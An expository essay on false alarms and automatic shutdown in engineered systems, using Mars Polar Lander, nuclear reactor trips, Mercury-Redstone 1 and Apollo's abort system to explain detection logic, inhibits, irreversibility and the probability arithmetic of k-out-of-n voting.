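# False alarms and automatic shutdown in autonomous systems

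## How a false alarm becomes an irreversible action

Many machines can stop themselves. A reactor drops its control rods when a reading goes too high, a driverless car pulls over after losing a sensor, a drone fires its parachute, and a software agent deletes files it has flagged as compromised. In each case, the machine responds to an alarm without waiting for a person. The alarm is an internal signal, or an inference from several signals, that indicates a hazard or fault. A false alarm occurs when there is no hazard or fault. The opposite error is a missed alarm, in which a real hazard raises no alarm or the alarm is ignored. A machine that responds readily will sometimes stop unnecessarily, but making it less responsive means it will sometimes keep operating despite a real hazard. This tradeoff matters most when the response can't be reversed.

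### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, apparently in working order. At 12:02 p.m. Pacific time it turned to the attitude it needed to enter the atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth, and the signal stopped as planned. Controllers expected it to touch down twelve minutes later, but they never heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a Special Review Board, which published its findings in March 2000 in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander*. The report's chapter on flight software contains a step-by-step reconstruction.

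The lander's engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of contact with the ground, or it might tip over. Each of its three legs carried a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched down. The software cut the engines on the first leg's signal, with the next leg as a backup in case the first sensor failed. The touchdown signal thus served as the alarm for the hazard of thrust after contact.

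At about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still under its parachute, its legs swung out and the jolt set off the touchdown sensors. In ground tests, this false signal typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. This is a simple persistence check, a rule that a signal must last before it counts. A false signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could never pass, one of 20 milliseconds or more always did, and anything in between passed or failed depending on when the readings fell.

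When a signal passed the check, the software stored the result as "true" and never reset it. The value stayed "true" for about a minute after the legs settled and the sensors stopped signaling, while the lander descended, separated from its parachute and lit its engines.

The software could not act on a touchdown signal until the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres. Engineers call this an inhibit, a block set in advance that keeps a given alarm from triggering its response. An override is the broader term for any means by which a person can stop, block or reverse an automatic response. As the inhibit lifted, the software ran a health check that marked any sensor as failed if it was signalling touchdown. By then the sensors correctly showed no touchdown, so they passed. The software then cut the engines because all three of its conditions were met: a stored touchdown signal, a healthy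 sensor and a lifted inhibit. The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second. Martian gravity would have accelerated it to about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour) by the time it hit the ground a little over two seconds later. The planned landing speed was 2.4 metres per second.

A sensor stuck permanently on would have done less damage than one that gave an intermittent signal. Engineers had tested the software with a stuck sensor. The health check caught the fault, the software ignored that leg, and the engines stopped properly on the signal from another leg. This gave the engineers some confidence in the design, but nobody tested a signal that came and went.

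Engineers and reviewers missed several chances to catch the error. The system requirements stated that the software should not use touchdown data until the lander was just above the surface, but engineers left that sentence out of the detailed software requirements, so no test covered it. A component test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal, but the people who reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later did not discuss it. In June 1998 technicians deployed the legs with the flight software running and saw no false signal, because a drawing error had led to miswired sensors. They corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but did not repeat the deployment. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior JPL experts listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, and the contractor's account of the design and testing satisfied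 them. The fault was discovered only afterwards, during a run on the next lander in the series, when a test engineer pressed the touchdown button too early, let go when he noticed, and was surprised to see the engines shut down anyway. The fix was one line of code that resets the stored value on every cycle.

This account is a reconstruction, because the lander sent no telemetry during its descent that could confirm the engines stopped early. The board could not rule out six other causes, including a landing site too rough to survive and a loss of control from shifting propellant. It nonetheless marked premature shutdown as the most probable cause and wrote that there was "little doubt" about it. Ground tests strongly support that finding. Engineers twice deployed the legs of the sister lander in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. One leg produced a long enough false signal in the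 first test and two legs did in the second, so the original software would have cut the engines both times. In his *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* to the House Science Committee, Young, who led a separate review, said that premature shutdown was almost certain if the lander reached its final descent, but that without telemetry nobody can know whether it got that far. His conditional conclusion seems right, since the software would very probably have destroyed the lander if it had reached 40 metres in working order.

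### Detector, decision logic, response, resulting state

Most automatic protection follows the same four stages. A detector produces a signal. Decision logic determines whether to treat the signal as real and whether to act on it. If the decision is to act, the system responds, and the response leaves it in a new state that may or may not be better than the old one.

Mars Polar Lander's detectors characteristically produced a brief false signal, and some of the engineers knew about it. The error was in the decision logic, which blocked engine shutdown above 40 metres but did not discard the signals it had received there. Spaceflight Now reported Young's view that the underlying cause was inadequate software design and systems tests. The shutdown itself worked as intended, but it was meant for a lander already on the ground and is fatal at a height of 40 metres.

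*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a general version of the arrangement. A monitor watches the machine's state and the commands from its main controller, human or automatic, and a backup controller replaces or alters those commands when safety requires it. The paper's opening example is a true alarm. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio. The aircraft's automatic ground-collision system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Had the alarm been false, the pilot would probably have suffered only an unwanted climb, because the response kept the aircraft flying.

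Automatic responses to an alarm differ in how easily they can be reversed. A shutdown stops a running system, such as an engine, a reactor or a motor. An automatic protective shutdown is also called a trip, and one set off by a false alarm is a spurious trip. It results in the loss of the system's output and of whatever depended on it. Abandonment gives up the task or the vehicle, as when a pilot ejects, a crew evacuates or a program discards a half-finished job. It is usually final, since a pilot who has ejected cannot return to the aircraft when the warning light turns out to be faulty. Self-protection gives priority to the equipment, as when a generator disconnects itself to prevent damage to its windings. If the alarm was false, the harm falls on whoever needed the electricity. One action can belong to more than one of these kinds, but the distinction helps identify who is harmed by a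 mistake.

A design is fail-safe if a failure leads to a state that does little or no harm. In older railway signals, for example, the arm fell to "stop" when the cable broke. The safe state is the condition a system moves to when it gives up its task, and designers assume it is low-risk. For automated road vehicles, this is called the minimal risk condition, and it is usually a stop, ideally out of traffic.

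How good that assumption is depends on what happens next. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at this moment. The safe set is the part of the constraint set from which the controller, with the brakes, thrust or steering it actually has, can keep the system within the rules from then on. Their example is a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it is in the constraint set, but it is plainly not in the safe set. The same is true of a lander 40 metres up with its engines off.

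### What makes an action irreversible

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo it with the time or resources that remain. The NASA document *Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* lists engine cutoff and parachute deployment during landing among the events that must succeed for a mission to reach its goals. Such events matter especially when they commit the spacecraft to something irreversible.

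Some actions are irreversible in themselves. An explosive bolt fires once, and a program that deletes the only copy of a file has nothing to restore it from. Others become irreversible through circumstances, as on Mars Polar Lander. Its twelve descent thrusters worked in pulses, so a gap in thrust was routine. But the touchdown monitor ended its sequence after issuing the shutdown command, so no later check could have caught the mistake, and the lander was about two seconds from the ground. Controllers on Earth could not have intervened, because a radio signal from Mars takes minutes to arrive, even when a spacecraft is transmitting. Similarly, a crew that has shut down a healthy aircraft engine can usually restart it at cruising height but may not have time just after take-off.

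Whether an action is reversible depends on the situation, so a designer who classifies responses only once, during bench testing, can misclassify them. A command that is usually harmless may be irreversible during the few seconds when a false alarm is most likely to trigger it.

### How many alarms are true

It is tempting to think that a good detector solves the problem. For rare hazards it does much less than its accuracy suggests.

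Take a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 hours of operation, and a detector that catches it 99% of the time. The same detector gives a false alarm once in 1,000 hours. Over 10,000 hours it will produce, on average, 0.99 true alarms and 10 false ones. The share of alarms that are true is

p = 0.99 / (0.99 + 10) ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. In general p = hd / (hd + f), where h is the rate at which the hazard occurs, d is the fraction of hazards the detector catches, and f is the rate of false alarms. The 99% describes what happens when the hazard is there. It gives no direct answer to the question that the decision logic faces, which is whether the hazard is there now that the alarm has come.

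Catching more hazards barely raises the share of alarms that are real. A detector that never missed a hazard would raise it only to 1 in 11, or about 9%. Cutting false alarms tenfold, to one in 10,000 hours, would raise it to about 50%, and so would using the same detector where the hazard is ten times as common.

The 9% is also an average over all operating hours, and the figure at a particular moment can be far from it. When Mars Polar Lander's legs deployed, the lander could not yet have touched down, so any touchdown signal had to be false. Just after the expected contact, the same signal from the same sensor would almost certainly have been true. The 40-metre gate was a sensible attempt to use that knowledge, but it failed because the software acted at 40 metres on a signal it had recorded at 1,500 metres.

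### When to act on an alarm

Knowing p does not settle what to do, because the two mistakes rarely cost the same. Let C_false be the cost of acting on a false alarm and C_miss the cost of ignoring a true one. If the system acts, it pays C_false whenever the alarm is false, an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. If it ignores the alarm, it pays C_miss whenever the alarm is true, an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when the first figure is smaller than the second, which rearranges to a threshold:

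act if p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If ignoring a true alarm is as harmful as acting on a false one, the system should act when the alarm is more likely true than false. If the alarm has only a 9% chance of being true, the system should act only when ignoring a true alarm would be more than about ten times as harmful as acting on a false one.

Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that a needless reactor shutdown causes a loss of one unit, mostly in electricity, and that ignoring a real hazard causes a loss of 1,000. Shutting down is then the better choice when the chance that an alarm is real exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and a 9% chance is well above that. Over 10,000 hours, an operator who shuts down for every alarm loses 10 units to ten needless shutdowns, while one who ignores every alarm expects to lose 990. The decision would be the same if the ratio between the two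 losses were 200 or 5,000.

A touchdown signal at 40 metres could have the same 9% chance of being true as the reactor alarm, but the right response would be the opposite, to leave the engines running. Cutting the engines on a false alarm destroys the lander. Ignoring a true alarm might also destroy it, if it tips over, but it might not, and the other legs have their own sensors. C_miss is therefore at most equal to C_false, and the threshold for acting is at least 50%. If a late cutoff overturned the lander one time in four, the threshold would be 80%. Acting on such alarms would destroy about ten landers for each one it kept upright.

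The rule is simpler than most real decisions. It assumes that acting on a true alarm prevents the harm; if a shutdown would prevent only half of it, C_miss should count only that half. The rule also needs figures for p and for the costs, and for rare events these may be little better than guesses. A large error in them would not change the answer for the reactor, but errors matter a great deal when the cost ratio is near ten. The rule also allows only two choices, acting on the alarm or ignoring it, when a system often has time for verification, which means gathering further evidence that an alarm is true before acting on it.

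Designers respond to these difficulties in four main ways. Some want the system to act at once, because they think a needless stop usually does less harm than a missed hazard and that a delayed response will sometimes come too late. Others want a second reading or an independent source to confirm the alarm before the system does anything it cannot undo. A third group would let a person decide, because people can consider circumstances that the designers didn't include in the logic. A fourth favors fail-operational design, in which the system continues its task at reduced speed or capability after an alarm.

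## The case for acting on the first warning

Engineers who want a machine to act immediately on a warning are usually thinking of a reactor or a factory machine. Both can be stopped, people understand the stopped state well, and a hazard in either can develop faster than anyone can diagnose it. These engineers can accept that most warnings are false, and they would stop the machine first and have people check afterward whether the warning was real.

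US law builds much of this view into reactor design. The General Design Criteria for nuclear plants appear in the eCFR, an online edition of federal regulations. Criteria 20 to 29 cover the equipment that detects trouble and the equipment that slows the chain reaction. Criterion 20 requires the protection system to act automatically, early enough to keep the fuel within its design limits during foreseeable upsets. Criterion 21 requires that no single failure disable the protection, and criterion 29 requires an "extremely high probability" that it will work during such upsets. None of the ten criteria limits how often the system may shut a reactor down unnecessarily.

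### Holding the rods up with electricity

Control rods absorb the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going. In a typical pressurized-water reactor, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. To trip the reactor, the protection system opens circuit breakers that cut the current to the magnets, and the rods fall in within a few seconds. Engineers call this de-energise-to-trip, because the reactor can shut down without power. The sensor circuits also treat a loss of power as a reason to trip. A healthy channel sends a steady signal, and the logic treats the loss of that signal as an alarm, so a cut wire or an unpowered sensor has the same effect as a real hazard. Most plants require alarms from two channels before the rods drop, so one cut wire brings the reactor closer to a trip without causing it.

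Boiling-water reactors insert their control rods from below, so gravity cannot pull them in. Electricity and compressed air together hold a set of valves shut. If either fails, the valves open and stored hydraulic pressure drives the rods in.

Under the general rule in Criterion 23, a protection system must fail into a safe state, or another state that its designers have shown to be acceptable, if it loses its power or connections or meets extreme conditions such as fire or steam. The rule deliberately accepts false alarms to avoid missing real hazards. For example, a broken wire that might have hidden a hazard causes a false alarm instead, so somebody will notice the fault and repair it.

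The trade does not cover every fault. A sensor stuck at a normal reading still sends its steady signal, which is one reason criterion 21 requires plants to be able to test each channel while the reactor runs. Automatic shutdown also depends on the breakers opening. At Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey, on 22 and 25 February 1983, both trip breakers stayed closed after receiving the signal to open, and operators shut down the reactor by hand each time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees US reactors, attributed this in *Issue 75* to worn relays that the plant had maintained improperly. It was a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent parts.

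### Why a trip runs to completion

Once a reactor trip begins, the signal that started it may disappear. For example, a high-power reading returns to normal as the control rods bring the power down. If the system stopped responding whenever the alarm cleared, it could halt a protective sequence halfway and leave the plant in a condition that nobody had analysed. Designers therefore make the response run to completion, whatever the later sensor readings.

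The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) included this rule in its 1971 standard for reactor protection, which defines a protective function as including the "initiation and completion of the protective action" (quoted in NRC 1999). The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* applied the same rule to trips that operators start by hand. A later standard, IEEE 603, which IEEE (1991) reissued with minimum criteria for all of a plant's safety systems, adds that a person must act deliberately to return the system to normal. Reviewers balloting on the 1980 edition questioned whether this wording prevented a system from ever stopping automatically. *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action* (Heil 1986) describes the changes made to clarify it.

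Reactor logic continues a response once it has begun, whereas Mars Polar Lander's software stored an old alarm until it was allowed to respond to it.

### The emergency stop button

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) applies similar reasoning to a person standing at a machine. A single human action must be enough to start an emergency stop. The stop must override the machine's other functions in every operating mode, but it must not disable protective ones such as the release of trapped people. It must hold until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. Designers must also ensure that nobody has to think through the effects of the stop before pressing the button.

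That last rule works only because designers have thought through the effects beforehand. They choose between cutting power at once and slowing the machine under power before cutting it. They may have to keep brakes running, or the magnets that grip a workpiece, because a sudden loss of either could injure someone. One button may cover only part of a line of linked machines if stopping the whole line would create new hazards. The standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and forbids designers from using the button as a substitute for other safeguards.

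### Four arguments for not waiting

The main argument is that a false alarm costs far less than an accident. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an industry site's unofficial tally of reactor trips ("scrams"), reports that over the past five years US units took about 11 days on average to return to full power after a trip. If a 1,000-megawatt unit produced nothing for those 11 days, and its electricity would have sold for an assumed $40 per megawatt-hour, the trip would cost about $10.6 million. If an accident would cost an assumed $100 billion, tripping is cheaper whenever the alarm has more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true. The 11-day average probably overstates the cost of a false alarm, since it includes trips after which the plant had real damage to repair.

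Checking also adds equipment that can fail, and even the short chain of parts at Salem failed. Suppose a detector catches 99% of hazards, and the system must wait for a second, independent detector of the same quality to agree. Both will catch a given hazard 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 98% of the time, so the share of missed hazards roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%.

The third concern is that damage can grow while the system checks the warning. A few seconds of verification would have used up much of the height that the F-16 with the unconscious pilot had left. Nuclear designers have a standard for this problem, which, according to its abstract on GlobalSpec, sets the minimum response time that a safety analysis must assume for an operator's action and helps determine which actions must be automatic.

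The fourth argument is that operators have reasons to hesitate. Tripping a reactor stops production immediately, and most of the alarms they have seen were probably false, so they can always find an innocent explanation for a new one. The NRC's *Item B-17* attributed 40% of the public risk from US plants to operators, and half of that share to their short-term response to an event. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically, though they did so because they misread the plant's condition.

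This evidence is weaker than it first appears. In the same analysis, the NRC expected new criteria for operator actions to remove only about 1% of the total risk through better short-term responses. Neither the 40% figure nor Three Mile Island shows that production pressure was the cause, and at Salem the operators tripped the reactor after the automatic system had failed to. It is easier to defend the narrower conclusion that people should find it easy to start a trip but hard to prevent one. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission guide gives this some support by recommending that the manual trip depend on as little equipment as possible.

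Supporters add that simple logic is easier to analyse. Four channels that can each be tripped or normal have 16 combinations, and an engineer can check them all. Software that also weighs a signal's history and plausibility has far more. Liu, Ma and Lane report that the reliability of digital control systems in nuclear plants is still hard to quantify, partly because operating experience is limited and partly because standard risk models represent the links between hardware and software poorly. But people disagreed about risk in the 1970s even with simple logic. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* recounts a dispute over how often existing reactors would fail to trip when needed, with estimates ranging from once in 1,000 reactor-years to well below once in a million.

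### What a needless trip costs

The main objection is that a trip carries its own risks. It stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing decay heat. By the usual approximation, this heat is 6 or 7% of full power at shutdown and about 1% an hour later. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is roughly 200 megawatts at first and 30 after an hour. If the plant cannot remove this heat, the fuel overheats even though the reactor is off. The trip also puts pipes and pumps through rapid changes in temperature and pressure, and it stops the plant from generating electricity.

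Every false alarm that trips the reactor makes the plant rely on its systems for removing decay heat and on its remaining power supplies. The design criteria address both. Criterion 34 requires a system that can remove decay heat despite a single failure, whether the electricity comes from the site or from the grid. Criterion 17 requires designers to minimise the chance that losing the plant's own output will bring down its other power supplies.

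Most reactor trips occur without complications. Johnson and Ma (2023), in *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, classified the events in unplanned trips at US plants and counted 46 in 2020, 42 in 2021 and 41 in 2022. Of these 129 events, 108 (84%) had no direct effect on the systems that remove decay heat. The other 21 could have impaired heat removal: 11 losses of feedwater, 7 losses of the normal heat sink, 2 losses of grid power and 1 partial loss of component cooling. Some of these failures caused the trip, and one trip can appear under more than one heading, so the count does not measure the harm done by tripping.

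The objection changes the calculation, since both mistakes can now end in a damaged core. Suppose, with invented figures, that ignoring a true alarm damages the core one time in ten and a needless trip does so one time in a million. Tripping is then safer if the alarm has more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true. A 9% chance would be too low to justify tripping only if needless trips damaged the core at least about one time in a hundred. The case for tripping therefore holds only in a plant that removes decay heat reliably.

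### The American record

US reactors trip far less often than they used to. Industry figures in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) show that unplanned automatic shutdowns fell by almost 90% between 1980 and 1995. According to an NRC fact sheet, the fleet of about 104 reactors had about 50 unplanned scrams in fiscal year 2007, or roughly one per reactor every two years. NukeWorker counted 760 trips from 2011 to 2025, an average of 51 a year, with a peak of 69 in 2013. Operators started about 40% of those trips manually. Johnson and Ma found that the most common kind of trip at pressurized-water reactors declined further between 2013 and 2022 (p = 0.009). Chance alone would rarely produce so clear a trend.

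These counts use different definitions, so joining them into a single curve would be misleading. Some include only automatic trips. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* page says that the underlying reports do not always make clear whether the reactor was critical or how far the plant had planned the shutdown. Still, the largest fall clearly came before the mid-1990s.

Defenders of prompt action say that utilities achieved this through better sensors, settings and maintenance, without slowing the protection. Good evidence supports the part about equipment. Burns, Wilson and Lim were already studying the problem for the US Department of Energy in 1979 (*Component Failures That Lead to Reactor Scrams*, 1980). Ma found that failure rates fell between 2013 and 2022 for several types of valve, pump and emergency generator (*NRC Reactor Operating Experience Analysis and Trend Summary*,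 2024). Auxiliary feedwater, a backup supply that removes decay heat in pressurized-water reactors, also became more reliable, but high-pressure core spray, an emergency cooling system in some boiling-water reactors, became less so.

Regulation probably helped too. An NRC backgrounder credits resident inspectors, the publication of performance data and more attention to human error. One NRC indicator measures the number of unplanned trips, manual or automatic, per 7,000 hours of critical operation. That gives a utility a reason to repair whatever causes its trips, but it could also make operators reluctant to trip a reactor when they should.

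The record is consistent with the defenders' reply but does not prove it. If plants had cut their trips by ignoring real hazards, serious events should have become more common, but the NRC reports that significant events have stayed near zero for more than 25 years. However, the trip counts include both false alarms and justified trips, so part of the decline must reflect fewer real faults. The counts also do not measure how quickly the protection acts. A plant could reduce its trips by moving a setting further from normal operation or adding a short delay, and the totals would look the same. Because reactors generally need two channels to agree before they trip, their record supports acting without waiting for a diagnosis more strongly than it supports acting on a single sensor.

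### When stopping first is the right rule

Acting on the first warning makes sense only if stopping is safer than continuing. This is true of a reactor as long as its cooling works, but not of every machine, and ISO has an exemption for machines that stopping would not make safer. It may also not be true of a robotaxi that would have to stop in a live traffic lane.

The machine must also reach a safe state before the hazard causes damage. Control rods can stop a reactor's chain reaction in seconds, but an airliner over the ocean may need hours to reach a runway. Its crew cannot respond to a fire warning by just stopping, and has to fight the fire in the air.

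Finally, people must be able to recover from a mistaken stop. Mars Polar Lander's controllers could not, but a reactor's operators can inspect the plant after a false alarm, reset the protection system and restart, losing a few days of electricity generation.

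## The case for confirming a warning before acting

Engineers who build rockets and aircraft are often unwilling to let one signal start an automatic response, because the vehicle is usually moving when a warning comes and some responses, such as cutting an engine or releasing a parachute, cannot be undone. They prefer to use extra time and equipment to check the warning first. NASA publicly learned why in November 1960, when a single false signal made a spacecraft run through much of its flight sequence on the launch pad.

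### Mercury-Redstone 1

Mercury-Redstone 1 was an uncrewed test of the type of rocket and capsule that later carried the first American into space. Its engine lit at 9 a.m. on 21 November and stopped almost at once. The rocket rose four or five inches and settled back on its fins. The escape tower, a small rocket for pulling the capsule away from a failing booster, shot up 4,000 feet without the capsule and landed about 400 yards away. Three seconds after the tower left, the capsule released a drogue parachute, then its main parachute and then the reserve.

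The launch team could not safely approach the rocket right away. According to NASA's *MR-1*, a history of the launch, the self-destruct system would stay armed until its battery ran down the next morning. The capsule still held live explosives, and a strong wind could have caught the hanging main parachute and toppled the rocket.

Engineers soon traced the shutdown to a plug in the rocket's tail. Its two prongs came out one after the other as the rocket rose, about half an inch apart. For the 21 milliseconds in between, the rocket had no electrical ground but one prong was still connected. This allowed a relay to close and signal a normal engine cutoff. Earlier Redstone missiles were lighter and left the pad faster, so they probably pulled both prongs out before the relay had time to close. Tests on the pad could not reveal the fault, because it appeared only when the rocket had lost its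 electrical ground. This explanation was still a theory when engineers reported it two days after the launch, but NASA designed its fixes around it.

The capsule's equipment worked as designed. A normal cutoff signal meant that the engine had finished a burn of about 140 seconds, so the capsule jettisoned its tower and released its parachutes. The signal indicated success rather than danger, so it was not strictly a false alarm, but the logic had the same weakness. One unconfirmed signal was enough to start a sequence that nobody could stop, at a time when the engine could not have finished its burn.

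NASA added a ground cable long enough to stay connected until all the plugs were out, and altered the circuits so that a cutoff signal could reach the capsule only after 130 seconds of thrust. Before then, only an abort command sent by hand from the ground could release the capsule. The cable removed one cause of a false signal, and the 130-second rule also protected the capsule against causes that nobody had thought of yet. The rule is an example of an arming window, a period outside which a signal cannot trigger its response. But if the engine had failed after 100 seconds, the capsule would have stayed attached until someone on the ground noticed and sent the command.

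### Apollo's Emergency Detection System

The Saturn V, which carried astronauts to the Moon, had a much more elaborate abort system. An abort meant cutting the engines and firing a rocket to pull the crew's capsule clear. A needless abort would end the mission and put the crew through an emergency landing, while a missed one could kill them.

According to IBM's *Apollo-Saturn Emergency Detection System Description* (1966), the system aborted automatically only in emergencies that would break up the rocket quickly. It did so if either the rocket rotated too fast about any axis or any two of the five first-stage engines fell below 89% of their rated thrust. The rotation limit was 20 degrees per second in roll. In pitch and yaw it was 3 degrees per second at first and 5 from about 20 seconds after liftoff.

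Three gyroscopes measured rotation about each axis, and three pressure switches monitored each engine. At least two of the three had to agree before the system counted an axis or engine as being in trouble. This 2-out-of-3 voting followed from a rule that no single failure inside the system should cause a needless abort or prevent a necessary one. The designers applied the rule to the inhibits too, giving each three relays so that one faulty relay could neither block an abort the crew needed nor defeat an inhibit they wanted.

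In slower emergencies, the system only lit lamps and moved needles, and the crew decided what to do. A single gyroscope could trigger the rotation warning, but it took two to trigger an automatic abort. This division was sensible because a false abort would end the mission, while a false warning would only distract the crew briefly.

The crew also needed two separate indications, from different sensing systems, before aborting by hand. In IBM's example, if a lamp showed that an engine had stopped and controllers radioed that their data showed the same, the crew still had only one indication, because both came from the same circuit and one fault could have produced both. If the lamp lit and the crew felt the acceleration drop, they had two.

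Automatic aborts also required an enabling signal from the launch complex, liftoff and a cabin switch in the right position. For the first 40 seconds of flight, or 60 on some missions, the system could pull the crew away but could not cut the engines, because the rocket might have fallen back on the launch area. Shortly before the first stage's planned shutdown, the rocket's sequencer turned off the two-engine trigger, since engines that stop on schedule look much like engines that fail. The times depended on the mission, and NASA's *Launch Escape Subsystem* reports that the detection system operated until 100 seconds after liftoff. Once the automatic triggers were off, the crew had to start any abort themselves.

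No crewed Saturn V launch ended in an abort, which suggests that the voting and inhibits kept false alarms from doing harm. But there were only ten such launches, and none tested whether the system would have caught a rocket that was breaking up. Engineers have still kept the approach. *Commercial Crew Abort System Design Evolution and Validation* (2015), which describes a detection system for the Atlas V rocket, finds that the principles of abort design have stayed very similar from one programme to the next. The amount of checking a designer can allow varies more, because the time between a failure and catastrophe ranges from a fraction of a second to many minutes, according to *Commercial Crew Launch Emergency Detection System*.

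### What agreement between detectors is worth

A second detector can turn a weak warning into a strong one. In the first section's example of a rare hazard, only about 9% of the detector's alarms were true. Now add an identical detector, have the system act only when both signal together, and assume that each false alarm lasts an hour. Two unrelated false alarms will overlap at a rate of

2 × f² × τ

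where f is the rate of false alarms from one detector, here one in 1,000 hours, and τ is how long each lasts. Over 10,000 hours this comes to 0.02 false alarms, against about 0.98 true ones, so about 98% of the joint alarms are true.

That is enough to change a decision. The threshold for cutting the lander's engines was an 80% probability of touchdown, assuming a late cutoff would overturn the lander one time in four. One detector's 9% is far below that threshold, and the joint 98% is well above it.

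The calculation depends heavily on the two detectors' false alarms being unrelated. If 5% of the false alarms occur in both detectors at once, because of a shared power supply or a jolt, the pair will give about 0.5 false alarms per 10,000 hours. The share of alarms that are true then drops to about 65%, and the lander should keep its engines running.

### The mathematics of voting

Chemical plants and oil platforms use voting too, and their engineers have worked out its effects in detail. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists lost production, stress on equipment and hazards during the restart as reasons to avoid false trips. Lundteigen and Rausand's later teaching material, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, adds that false trips make people lose confidence in the protection, and that some are themselves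 dangerous, such as an airbag inflating in a moving car. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, nevertheless classes false trips as safe failures.

Let s be the rate at which one channel gives a false trip signal, and R the time it takes to find and repair the fault. If either of two channels can trip the plant (1-out-of-2), false trips occur at a rate of 2s. In a 2-out-of-3 system, one of the three channels must go wrong first, which happens at a rate of 3s. One of the other two must then go wrong before the repair is complete, and the chance of that is about 2sR. Multiplying the two gives 6s²R. For any system that needs k of its n channels, with k at least 2, Lundteigen and Rausand give

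false trips = n × C(n − 1, k − 1) × sᵏ × Rᵏ⁻¹

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 channels from the remaining n − 1. This version leaves out shared causes.

Channels can also fail silently, so that they would not respond to a real hazard. Let d be the rate of silent failures in one channel and T the time between the tests that reveal them. The chance that the channel has failed rises from zero just after a test to about dT just before the next, so it averages dT/2. The chance that two channels have both failed rises with the square of the time since the test and averages (dT)²/3. A 2-out-of-3 system cannot act once any two of its channels have failed. There are three possible pairs, so its average chance of missing a hazard is about (dT)².

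The table uses invented but reasonable figures: s = 0.1 a year, R = 8 hours, d = 0.02 a year and one test a year.

| Channels needed to trip | False trips | Average time between false trips | Chance of missing a real hazard | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-1 | s | 10 years | dT/2 | 1% |
| 1-out-of-2 | 2s | 5 years | (dT)²/3 | 0.013% |
| 2-out-of-2 | 2s²R | 55,000 years | dT | 2% |
| 2-out-of-3 | 6s²R | 18,000 years | (dT)² | 0.04% |

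Waiting for a second detector to confirm a warning roughly doubles the share of missed hazards in a 2-out-of-2 system, as supporters of acting at once point out. A 2-out-of-3 system, which adds a third detector but still needs only two to agree, misses hazards 25 times less often than a single detector does and trips falsely about 1,800 times less often.

A two-out-of-three system is also the smallest that satisfies Apollo's rule. A k-out-of-n system can tolerate k − 1 channels that signal falsely and n − k that have failed silently. For both numbers to be at least one, k must be at least 2 and n at least 3.

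The estimate of 18,000 years is too high because the formula assumes that channels fail independently. A lightning strike, a bad batch of parts or a technician's repeated mistake can affect all three. Engineers call the share of failures with such a common cause β, and Lundteigen and Rausand account for it by adding βs to the rate of false trips. If β is 5%, the 2-out-of-3 system trips falsely about every 200 years instead of every 18,000.

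Almost all of those trips come from shared causes, so faster repairs hardly help. Even if each repair took a week instead of eight hours, the interval would fall only to about 166 years. Reducing β to 1% would raise it to about 950 years. Separating the channels, or using different makes of sensor, is therefore a much better use of money than speeding up repairs.

Shared causes also weaken the case for 1-out-of-2. They add βdT/2, or 0.05%, to each system's chance of missing a hazard, bringing the totals to about 0.06% for 1-out-of-2 and 0.09% for 2-out-of-3. The 1-out-of-2 system loses most of its advantage in catching hazards but still trips falsely every five years.

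The 5% is an assumption, and it is hard to check. IEC 61508 has a checklist for estimating β, but Lundteigen and Rausand warn that it may not suit false trips, which can have different causes from failures to shut down. For example, a stuck actuator may stop a valve from closing when it should, but it will not make the valve close too early. Estimates also vary by method. The PDS method, from the Norwegian oil industry, gives twice as many shared-cause trips for a 2-out-of-3 system, which would cut the 200 years to 100.

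Designers also have to decide how to count a channel they know is faulty. If they count it as a vote to trip, one more alarm will shut down the plant, so a 2-out-of-3 system behaves like a 1-out-of-2 system until someone repairs the channel. If they leave it out, the other two channels must agree, and the system becomes more likely to miss a hazard. If repairs are slow, this choice can matter as much as the original number of channels.

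Voting among sensors does not prevent false shutdowns caused by faults elsewhere in the system. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a pipeline with two shutdown valves that close when any two of four pressure sensors signal a problem. A fault in either valve can also close it and stop the flow. If each valve did this once in 50 years on average, the pipeline would stop needlessly about every 25 years, even with perfect sensors.

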